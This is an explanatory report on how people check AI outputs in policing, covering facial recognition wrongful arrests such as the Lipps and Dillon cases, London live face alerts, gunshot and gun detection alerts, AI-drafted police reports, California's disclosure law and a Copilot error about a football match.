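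A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and Tennessee driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). PPC Land reported that Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, at first described the department's work as "additional investigative steps independent of AI". The comparison was independent in that a person made it, but it was another judgment of resemblance, and the detective already had a name when he made it.

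The state's attorney's office, the county's prosecutor, reviewed the case and charged Lipps with eight felonies. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025, while she was looking after four young children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Tennessee first dealt with a probation matter, which may explain part of the delay. In North Dakota she couldn't pay the $100,000 bail.

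Lipps's public defender, Jay Greenwood, obtained bank records showing that she was buying things in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (Gall, 2026). Card payments don't prove who was holding the card, but this evidence didn't depend on anyone's judgment of a face. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Lipps left jail on 24 December, more than five months after her arrest.

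| Reviewer | What they had | What they could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo police | The fake card and the Clearview result | Is the woman on the card the woman in the bank? |
| Fargo detective | That result, the bank video and pictures of Lipps | Which image did West Fargo search? Where was Lipps at the time? |
| State's attorney | The file from the police | What links Lipps to Fargo apart from her face? |
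| Judge | The warrant application | How did police come to suspect someone in Tennessee? |
| Public defender | The charges and his client | Where was she at the time? He asked, and got the records |

The earlier reviewers could have asked whether Lipps had travelled to North Dakota, the question that led to her release, and the detective was best placed to ask it. Her lawyers told KFGO (2026) that they had seen no sign that officers checked this. An early phone call to Lipps might have led police to the same bank records. Police sometimes avoid warning a fraud suspect, but they could also have sought the records without telling her.

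Zibolski said the county jail didn't tell his department when Lipps arrived, and that police could have resolved the matter sooner if it had. A call from the jail would not have prevented the arrest or her months in Tennessee, but it might have shortened her time in North Dakota.

### What Fargo admits and what it disputes

At a press conference on 24 March 2026, Zibolski admitted that his department had overlooked steps in the investigation and made a wrong assumption about the search. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He had found no malicious or intentional misconduct and said there might be no disciplinary action. His interim successor said that the investigation "could have been more complete", but that prosecutors might file charges again if they found further evidence. One of Lipps's lawyers complained that the authorities had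 never formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026 for $10 million. Her complaint, as described in TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and didn't match the description of the woman in the video. It also alleges that he didn't disclose that the match came from the fake card or that a match is only a lead. According to the suit, Fargo had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition at the time. The city denies all the allegations, and in November it asked the federal court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing the same claims again.

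### Whether Fargo's new checks would have stopped the error

The day after the press conference, the Fargo Police Department issued a formal policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). It allows searches for suspects in felonies and serious misdemeanours when other ways of identifying them have failed. The table applies the policy's main checks to the Lipps case.

| Check in the policy | Would it have stopped the error? |
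|---|---|
| A supervisor approves the request for a search | Probably not, because no match exists yet |
| Officers may not use another police department's system | It would have blocked this match, but a state or federal search can also return a look-alike |
| Officers should submit all probe images from the incident | Possibly, if a search of the bank photographs had failed to return Lipps |
| Officers record who ran the search and what it found | Possibly, if doing so had exposed the wrong assumption |
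| A supervisor reviews the case before it goes to a prosecutor | Probably, if the supervisor had asked where Lipps was at the time |

The last check is the most promising because it comes after the match and requires "additional independent investigative steps and evidence". But the policy doesn't define "independent". Its four examples of ways to confirm an identity are interviews, phone data, bank records and a review of open social media accounts. Bank records cleared Lipps. The detective looked at her social media accounts, and a supervisor who followed the policy could accept that as confirmation.

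The policy is also weaker than Detroit's at later stages. It has no rules on what officers must tell a judge about a match when they apply for a warrant, or on showing the matched person to a witness. One of Lipps's lawyers thinks detectives should have shown her photograph to eyewitnesses in a line-up. A witness who had noticed the culprit's build or tattoos might have rejected her, but one who remembered only the face might have picked her out and made the case look stronger.

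A policy requirement that officers state where the suspect was at the time of the crime, and how they know, would address the Lipps error more directly than another approval. Supervisors could easily check whether officers had met it, and a photograph would rarely be enough to do so.

### What judges learn about the match

Police do not always tell the court how they found a suspect. In their complaint against Gatlin, police wrote that he "has been identified" but did not explain how. In the Kimberlee Williams case, Maryland police did not tell the court that a face search had produced her name. One reason is the rule that a match is only a lead. Lazzaro reports that police don't present matches in court because they don't consider them proof of guilt.

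This leaves judges badly informed about line-ups in particular. If an application mentions only that a witness picked the suspect, the judge will read it as ordinary eyewitness evidence. A judge who doesn't know about the face search has no reason to suspect that the witness picked a look-alike of the offender.

The *First Amended Complaint* in the Dillon case describes the opposite problem, in which police mentioned the match but overstated its strength. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. According to the complaint, the probe image was probably an officer's photograph of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. A sergeant at another agency ran the search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The warrant application repeated that phrase. A judge could easily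 mistake that score for a 93% chance that the match is right.

The application also said that the restaurant's manager had picked Dillon from a line-up. She had been working that night but had not seen the whole encounter, and police never showed any photographs to the girl. According to the complaint, the investigator left out other facts that he knew:

| What the investigator knew | Why it mattered |
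|---|---|
| The manager called the culprit a regular customer | Dillon lived hundreds of miles away |
| Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles over three days | It gave no support to the idea that he had driven there |
| Dillon had denied it by phone and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Police could have compared the scar with the footage |

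The missing vehicles are weak evidence on their own, since cameras don't cover every road and Dillon could have travelled another way. The "regular customer" remark is much stronger evidence. The complaint also suggests the culprit had ordered through an app, so the restaurant's records might have led police to the right man without comparing faces.

A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest. The claims in Dillon's suit are still allegations. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's face recognition system told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that results are "never 'matches'" and that only an officer who relied solely on a result would be liable. Dillon named that sheriff in his original suit in June 2026 but not in the amended version in July.

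A federal judge in Kentucky has taken a firmer position, writing that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, used a face search to identify him as a suspect in a cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith made the statement on 6 November 2026, when he refused to dismiss Osorio's suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

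The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The judge saw "good reason" to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. A judge considering such a request generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling doesn't decide who is right. It also doesn't bind other courts, but it gives officers a personal reason to look for corroboration and to describe the match honestly.

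Detroit's report on the match gives judges some of what they need, including the probe image and a warning that the result is not an identification. In a good warrant application, police would also explain how they found the suspect, list the evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, and disclose anything that suggests they have the wrong person. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has approved a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

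### The police case for face searches

Police say face recognition helps them solve difficult cases. Their best-known example is the investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which has led to more than 1,200 convictions. Investigators also collected phone location data and social media posts, so the example supports using matches as leads, but it doesn't show how many of the convictions depended on a face search.

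Clearview has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, more than a sixth of all US law enforcement agencies. Good systems do very well in laboratory tests, but Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University says nobody has independently tested how accurate facial recognition is in ordinary police use, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

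Some supporters of facial recognition blame wrongful arrests on the police rather than the software. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* makes this argument, and the eight cases give it some support, because basic police work would probably have cleared most of the people before their arrest. But better software can also find closer look-alikes, who are harder for both witnesses and officers to reject, so investigators have to do more to check a match.

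A strict corroboration rule would also let some guilty shoplifters go, because a clear video may be the only evidence and police may not have time to seek phone or bank records. Florence police made four arrests without independent corroboration, according to the Washington Post, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor defended letting officers use "common sense" to decide whether two pictures show the same person. But people often misjudge unfamiliar faces, so letting some guilty shoplifters go seems reasonable if it avoids jailing someone over a resemblance, especially when the crime is minor.

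### Why the number of wrongful arrests is unknown

Published counts of wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States differ because they have different dates and definitions. The Washington Post counted at least eight in January 2025. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026, and Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in July, after learning that Jacksonville police had wrongly arrested Jalil Richardson.

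The newspaper included Vernau, but the ACLU lawyers did not, presumably because the software had identified him correctly. Their list doesn't include Osorio either. Adding both men to the 15 gives at least 17 known cases.

Cases also take a long time to become public. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, but her arrest became public only in April 2026. In half of the 12 earlier cases for which Dillon's lawyers give both dates, the first public report came 11 months or more after the arrest. The number of known arrests from 2025 and 2026 will therefore probably rise even if police make no more mistakes.

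Other cases may never become public. An earlier investigation by the same newspaper, described in Biometric Update, reviewed records of more than 1,000 criminal cases and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about face searches. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it. Some innocent people may also plead guilty. A lawyer for Robert Williams told Fortune that people often face great pressure to do so when a match and a line-up both identify them.

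None of these counts shows how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know how many people police arrested after a match and how many of them were innocent. Seventeen wrongful arrests would be 1.7% of 1,000 arrests but only 0.017% of 100,000. Most departments don't have to report their searches, and few keep records of them.

The counts also can't show what share of false matches the checks catch, because the ones reviewers stopped don't lead to lawsuits or news stories. Detroit's settlement required police to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a match preceded an arrest or a warrant, and to record whether independent evidence supported it. Such an audit can show how often police skipped corroboration, even when nobody knows whether the person arrested was guilty.

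## Live alerts: checks made in seconds or minutes

A detective with a face match from an old video can spend weeks looking for an alibi, but an officer with a live alert has only until the person walks out of sight. That is too little time to ask a bank for card records or a second analyst for a blind comparison. Unlike the detective, though, the officer can question the person on the spot.

People checking a live face alert also have less to establish, mainly whether the person it flags is the one on the watchlist. Police put people on a watchlist because the police or the courts already want them, or because a court has placed conditions on them. If the alert is right, that earlier record can justify an arrest, and the software has only shown where the person is. In the wrongful arrests described in the last section, the suspicion came from the match itself.

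### How officers check a live face alert

Officers are alerted only to faces whose match score reaches the software's threshold. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) never sets it below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The Police National Database's software has its own scale, so the 0.80 threshold tested on it isn't necessarily stricter. The Met's watchlist held about 15,000 to 19,000 people in 2026.

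When a score reaches the threshold, officers see the camera image beside the watchlist photograph and decide what to do, as Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Met's policy. The system blurs all other faces on the officers' screens and immediately deletes the biometric data from those faces.

The operator who compares the two images has the usual difficulty with strangers' faces and already knows that the software has matched them. False alerts are also rare. In the Met's log for 2026, there were about ten alerts per deployment and one known false alert for every 17 deployments. An operator who worked one deployment a week would see a false alert about every four months, so the low-prevalence effect could well make operators too ready to accept a match.

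An officer on the street then decides whether to approach. With a camera van, that officer may be a few metres from the operator. The Met is now adding lamppost cameras that staff monitor remotely while officers wait nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the force plans to bring them to Soho and the West End by the end of the year, after a pilot in Croydon. When the operator works remotely, it is more important that their doubts reach the officer along with the alert.

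Questioning the person on the spot is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on their resemblance to the watchlist photo. The officer can ask for a name, a date of birth and an identity document, and compare the answers with the watchlist record. A look-alike will usually have a different name and can often prove it.

### Two ways to count false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces scanned, 2,878 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The confirmed false alerts were 0.6% of all alerts (one in 169) and 0.0004% of all faces scanned (about one in 270,000).

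The Met uses the second method for its "false alert rate", which measures how likely a passer-by is to trigger a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, and the two figures can differ widely even for a single afternoon. In Croydon on 9 January, one of nine alerts was false, but the Met's log records the rate as 0.01%.

By June 2026, a facial recognition trial by the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology.

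| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were wrong | Share of faces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.6% | 0.0004% |
| Met, Croydon, 9 January 2026 | 7,720 | 9 | 1 | 11% | 0.01% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.0003% |

The railway trial had about as many false alerts per face scanned as the Met. But it had one false alert and no correct ones, whereas the Met had about 168 correct alerts for each false one. If people on the Met's watchlist had been a hundred times rarer in the crowds, all else being equal, about 37% of its alerts would have been false. An agency that moves its cameras to a quieter or more law-abiding place should therefore expect a larger share of false alerts from the same software. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak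 results from rail trial* that the railway trial eventually scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

The share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner, a local news site. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the fixed cameras in the six-month Croydon pilot scanned 470,000 faces and raised one false alert. The pilot led to 173 arrests, so the share of false alerts there was probably below 0.6% too.

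The 17 false alerts in the 2026 log are a minimum, because the log counts another 49 unconfirmed alerts as true. Even if all 49 were false, the share of false alerts would rise only to 2.3%. The log also has clerical errors. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives a false alert rate of 0.00008%, which is a hundred times too low by the Met's own method.

### How often officers stop the wrong person

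The log records about 1,500 arrests and about 1,050 alerts with "no action", but not how many people officers stopped. "No action" could mean that officers lost someone in the crowd, chose not to approach, or spoke to a person who was obeying a court's conditions.

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's annual report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. They arrested none of the ten.

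The operator's comparison and the decision to approach therefore caught at most 40% of the false alerts, and possibly fewer, because officers may have failed to reach some of the four. Officers caught the rest by talking to the person. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) quotes Western Australia's police commissioner as saying that each of the trial's nine false alerts led to an interaction but not an arrest. Across the two forces, officers stopped or spoke to 15 of 19 wrongly flagged people. This small sample suggests that the conversation provides most of the protection against a wrongful arrest, though it means stopping an innocent person.

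Police in Western Australia gave their error rate as 0.00065% of faces, a calculation that Civil Liberties Australia disputes. The trial led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate alert and there were no others, about 3% of alerts were wrong. Alerts that led to none of these outcomes would lower that figure.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. How plausible chance is as an explanation depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If everyone was equally likely to be misidentified and half the passers-by were Black, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a quarter were Black,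 that would happen about once in 2,400 times. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, since a false alert requires someone on the list who resembles the passer-by.

A stop can also go badly when officers suspect the alert is wrong. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement.

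The officers had noticed the likely error, but their doubt didn't end the stop. A force could prevent this by deciding in advance what evidence is enough to let someone go. If officers don't accept a document with a different name and date of birth, they should have a specific reason to think it is false.

### Number plates and gunshots

Automatic number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate to text and check it against a list of wanted vehicles. An officer can verify part of the alert in seconds by reading the plate in the photograph, because a person can usually see whether the software has mistaken an 8 for a B. The officer should also check that the vehicle's make and colour match the record and, in the United States, that the state that issued the plate matches too.

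A correct plate reading can still lead to a wrong stop if the record is out of date, for example if the owner has recovered a stolen car but it is still on the list. The photograph can't show this, so the officer or a dispatcher has to check the current record before the stop. Even then, the driver may not be the person police want.

In *false positives*, a collection of articles on the website Techdirt, Cushing and Masnick blame a growing number of wrong alerts on the expansion of Flock Safety's camera network in the United States. More cameras would produce more wrong alerts even if the error rate stayed the same, so the increase alone doesn't show that the plate readers or the checks are getting worse.

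A person usually checks a gunshot detection alert before it goes to the police. New York City has more than 2,000 microphones from the company ShotSpotter. When they pick up a suspected shot, software classifies the sound, and ShotSpotter's staff confirm or change the classification. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* says the company designed this review to take less than 60 seconds.

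ShotSpotter told the news agency AP that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. This is the company's own figure, not the result of an audit, and it doesn't measure what share of the software's errors reviewers catch. If the software misclassified 10 sounds in 100 and reviewers changed only those 10, correcting them all, the disagreement rate would be 10%. The rate would be the same if the software misclassified 15 sounds and reviewers corrected 8 of them but also changed 2 correct classifications, leaving 9 errors.

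Experts told AP that the time pressure could lead reviewers to choose "gunshot" when in doubt. That may be sensible, since someone can die if a shooting is missed, but it sends police more false positives. ShotSpotter sent its clients 291,726 gunfire alerts in 2021.

Auditors in New York examined eight months in 2022 and 2023 and found that between 80% and 92% of ShotSpotter alerts were not confirmed as shootings, according to the security association ASIS International. The company claims 97% accuracy and says an analytics firm has verified that figure. The two figures must measure different things. An unconfirmed alert may have been a firework, or a real shot that left no casing, victim or witness, so the true error rate could be well below 80%. Even so, an officer on the way to an alert shouldn't assume there has been a shooting just because a reviewer listened to the recording.

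### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, analysed its camera footage and flagged his Doritos packet as a possible firearm. Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* gives the times from the school district's records.

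| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software flagged a possible gun |
| By 7:06 pm | The district's safety staff cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert |
| About 7:23 pm | Police arrived |

The principal, Kate Smith, didn't know that the safety staff had cancelled it when she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The officer called for more police, according to TheHub.news' *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student*.

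Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that several officers pointed guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found no weapon. Accounts differ on whether the crisp packet was in his pocket or on the ground nearby. Allen later said he had feared for his life.

The reviewers caught the error within two minutes. Smith raised the alarm at least 11 minutes after that, and police arrived about six minutes later. The staff had already made the right decision, but it needed to reach Smith. More reviewers or a better detector might have prevented other errors.

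A cancellation protects someone only if it reaches everyone who might act on the alert:

share of false alerts stopped = catch rate × chance that the cancellation reaches everyone in time

If reviewers catch 95% of false alerts but the cancellation reaches everyone only 90% of the time, the system stops about 86% of false alerts. Sending an alert to more people makes it harder to reach everyone with the cancellation. If five people receive an alert and each has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them misses it.

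A school could hold each alert until a reviewer confirms it. A lost message would then mean that nobody responds, which is harmless if the object is a crisp packet but could be disastrous if it is a gun. Warning staff immediately saves time in a real attack, but the cancellation then has to be as hard to miss as the alert. Reviewers could send it to the same people by the same route and phone anyone who doesn't acknowledge it.

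The people who handled the alert later could also have asked about its status. Smith could have contacted the safety staff before reporting a 13-minute-old alert, and the school officer could have asked whether anyone had reviewed it. Once the call went out, a dispatcher had about six minutes to check the alert's status while officers were on their way. None of these checks would have required officers to assume that the student was unarmed.

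According to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*, the superintendent and Omnilert defended the system as one with human verification, and the police said their officers had responded proportionally to the information they had. The district and the company blamed poor lighting for the misidentification and said the system had worked as designed. But a design that includes human verification should also cover what happens after the reviewer decides. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that county officials called for a review. The district now plans to retrain staff every year and has clarified how principals and school officers should handle after-hours alerts.

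### What an officer should verify before an arrest

Sometimes the alert comes from outside the police. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, covers a wrongful-arrest suit against the police in Reno, Nevada. The suit raises questions about false matches and reliance on private security systems.

An officer called to a business after such a match may know very little about it. The business chose the watchlist, the photographs and the threshold, and its guard may have accepted the result without looking closely. The guard may sincerely say that the system has identified the person, but is only repeating the software's output. Officers need training to recognise this, because a confident guard can sound like an independent witness.

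A business may keep its own list of people it doesn't want on the premises, but being on that list doesn't make someone wanted by the police. The officer can first ask what the person on the list is supposed to have done, and whether the guard saw the flagged person do anything today. The officer can then check the flagged person's documents against official records and compare details such as height, age and scars with the description of the person on the list.

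If the documents contradict the match, the officer should treat that as evidence against the match. Otherwise the officer might assume the software is right and the documents are fake, and then no document could correct the error. An official record that confirms the name, photograph and date of birth on a licence is much stronger evidence of identity than a resemblance. If real doubt remains, fingerprints may settle it, but the officer needs lawful grounds to hold the person in the meantime.

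| Alert | What officers or reviewers can often establish in minutes | What usually has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Live face alert | Whether this is the person on the list, and whether the record is current | Whether the person is guilty of the offence |
| Private security match | Who the person is, and whether police have any reason of their own to hold them | Whether the person was involved in an earlier incident |
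| Number-plate alert | Whether the software read the plate correctly, and whether police still want the vehicle | Who was driving at the time of a crime |
| Gunshot alert | Whether it sounds like gunfire and, once officers arrive, whether anyone is hurt | Who fired, and often whether there was a shot at all |
| Suspected gun on camera | Whether a reviewer has cancelled the alert, and what the image appears to show | Why the person had the object, if it was a gun |

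How long officers can wait also depends on the danger. They can't ignore a report of a gun while someone studies the image, but they can keep asking for the result on the way and slow down if it changes. When a face alert is for a missed court date, officers lose little by letting a doubtful match go, because they can still look for the wanted person at home.

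## AI-drafted police reports, filings and court orders

Someone reviewing a drafted text usually has more time than an officer with a live alert, who has a few minutes to answer one main question. But one page can contain dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong. The reviewer has to check each one and then look for anything important that the draft leaves out.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

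The reviewer first splits the text into claims. "The man smelled of alcohol and ran when officers told him to stop" contains at least four: he smelled of alcohol, officers told him to stop, he ran, and the order came before he ran.

The next step is to trace each claim to a source that could show whether it is true, such as footage, an official record or a court judgment. For example, a body-camera recording can show whether an officer gave an order before a man ran, but only the officer can confirm what the man smelled of.

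Finally, the reviewer checks the source for anything the draft left out, because reading the draft alone won't reveal omissions. For example, one officer may have shouted "stop" while another shouted "move". A draft that omits this could mislead the reader even if every word is true.

The last step, checking for omissions, usually takes the longest. Suppose a report makes 30 claims about three hours of video. If the software links each claim to a moment in the recording, a reviewer who spends a minute on each claim needs half an hour. To find what the report left out, the reviewer may have to watch all three hours. The officer who was there can spot some omissions from memory, but a supervisor, prosecutor or defence lawyer can't.

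Checking a sample takes less work but can miss many of the errors. If 3 of a draft's 30 claims are wrong and the reviewer checks 10 at random, the reviewer has a 28% chance of missing all three and on average finds one. A reviewer can do better by starting with the claims that matter most, such as those that establish an element of the offence or justify a search.

Many reviewers don't have time even for that. Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people with experience of US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford one, for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The interviewees thought AI was most promising for working through large volumes of digital evidence, and they wanted a person to verify the results. The paper cites caseloads of up to 1,000 clients per lawyer in Louisiana. A lawyer who worked 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 clients would have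 two hours for each, less than the length of the video in the example.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

The best-known tool for drafting police reports is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer edits the narrative, adds what is missing and submits it.

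Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, describe an early user in Oklahoma City, Sergeant Matt Gilmore, who had spent nearly an hour searching for suspects with a police dog. AI drafted his report in eight seconds. The draft included the colour of a car, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore didn't remember hearing.

That detail may well have been right, but Gilmore couldn't confirm it from memory and would have had to check the recording. An officer who reads such a detail may also come to "remember" it later, a risk the ACLU calls contamination of memory. Memory is a much better check if the officer writes or dictates a short account before opening the draft, just as a fingerprint examiner can record the features of a mark before seeing a suspect's print.

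Because the software works from sound, it tends to leave out things the officer saw but didn't mention, such as a gesture or an injury. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, made this point after police there tested the software, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Officers have to add those details themselves, and a supervisor who reads only the narrative won't know that any are missing.

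The software can also pick up the wrong sounds. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), a critique of Axon's claims about quality, cites a Utah draft in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. Any reader would catch that mistake, but a knife mentioned in the film would have been much harder to notice as an error, because knives do turn up in police reports. According to the ACLU, customers have also told Axon that the tool does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and radio chatter.

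Axon has added features to Draft One to make officers read the reports they submit. The software leaves bracketed gaps, which the officer has to fill or delete, and prompts the officer to confirm that the report is accurate. Departments can also have it insert obvious mistakes for the officer to remove. These features test whether the officer has read the draft, but not whether the officer has checked it against the recording, because an officer can delete a silly sentence and fill in the gaps without replaying anything. A plausible planted error, such as the wrong street name, would be a better test, but the department would need a reliable way to remove it before the report reached a prosecutor.

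In an investigation published in July 2025, EFF found that Draft One kept no record of which parts of a report the AI had written. A supervisor therefore couldn't tell whether an officer had corrected ten errors or none. If a mistake came to light in court, the officer could blame the software, and the defence would have no draft to check that explanation against.

### What studies have found

Supporters of these tools mainly promise that they will save officers time. Axon has advertised a time saving of 82% by the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, but Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that the figure came from officers' own estimates.

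The strongest test so far is a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, which Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and colleagues reported in *No Man's Hand* (2024). Following an analysis plan they had published in advance, they compared 755 reports by 85 officers, some written with Draft One and some without. The software made no significant difference to how long officers spent writing. Anchorage's police reached the same conclusion. The ACLU cites a study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which another AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

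These results don't show whether the officers checked their drafts well. An officer who saves ten minutes of typing may spend them replaying the recording, which may improve the report, or fixing clumsy wording, which may make it no more accurate. Either way, the report takes as long as before. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the finished reports with the footage.

In a later study of report quality, which the ACLU summarises, Adams and colleagues recruited 92 officers of sergeant rank or above, who had approved police reports for an average of 22 years. They used 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers did no better than chance at identifying the AI reports, but they rated those reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. AI assistance also led to longer words and made the reports harder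 to read.

The accuracy result is weaker than it may look. The reviewers rated how accurate the reports seemed rather than counting errors against the recording. Accuracy was also one of five qualities they rated, and its result had a p-value of 0.038. With five unrelated measures and no real differences, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 18% of the time. The coin-toss result has a clearer lesson for agencies. Supervisors can't rely on noticing which reports need extra checking, so someone has to tell them.

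Axon's own study, which the company published as a marketing document, also hid from reviewers which narratives came from Draft One. Twenty-four experts in policing, criminal law or equity each rated ten of the 120 narratives, and each narrative received two ratings. Such a study can show whether a report is clear and well organised, but a fluent false statement can score as well as a true one unless the reviewer checks the evidence.

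None of these studies measured what share of errors human reviewers catch. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, conclude that the tools can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts, but nobody has established how many the officers catch. Police departments are adopting the tools anyway. *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan, where the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

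### California's disclosure law

California's governor signed SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports, on 10 October 2025 (Police1, *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*). Utah has also passed a law on them. California's requirements for each police agency are in *Penal Code section 13663*.

| Requirement | How it helps someone check the report |
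|---|---|
| Name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of the report | Supervisors, lawyers and judges know to check it against the recording |
| Have the officer sign that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true | The officer can't easily blame the software later |
| Keep the first AI draft for as long as the report | Others can see what the officer changed |
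| Record who used the AI and which footage it worked from | Others can find the source and compare it with the text |

A defence lawyer who has the footage, the first draft and the final report can work out whether the software made an error that the officer missed, or the officer added it. But if the final report is identical to the draft, the draft may have been perfect or the officer may not have read it. The law also states that a draft is not the officer's statement, which makes it harder for a lawyer to present a mistake in the draft as something the officer said.

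The law's definition of AI refers to systems that draft reports from camera footage or from an officer's dictation. It may therefore not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and pastes the result into a report. That would be a significant gap, since staff often use such tools without telling anyone.

Public defenders supported the law. Kate Chatfield, who heads their state association, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives often become "the default truth". If a prosecutor and a judge both start from the same report, they can both miss an error in it.

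### The football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police were preparing for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. An intelligence manager asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about Maccabi's last visit to the UK. Copilot returned a match against West Ham, which the force later dated to 9 November 2023. West Ham played Olympiacos that day, not Maccabi, as any list of the club's results would have shown.

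In a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, Guildford (2026), then chief constable, traced how the error spread. The table combines his account with a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*.

| Date in 2025 | Who could have caught it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager | Emailed the search results to the silver commander, who ran the operational planning |
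| From 5 September | The silver commander | Noted them in the operational plan |
| 17 September | Senior officers at the "gold" strategy meeting | Heard them in a briefing |
| 23 October | The silver commander | Included the match in a written report for the city's Safety Advisory Group |
| By 24 October | The most senior level of the force | Approved the report |
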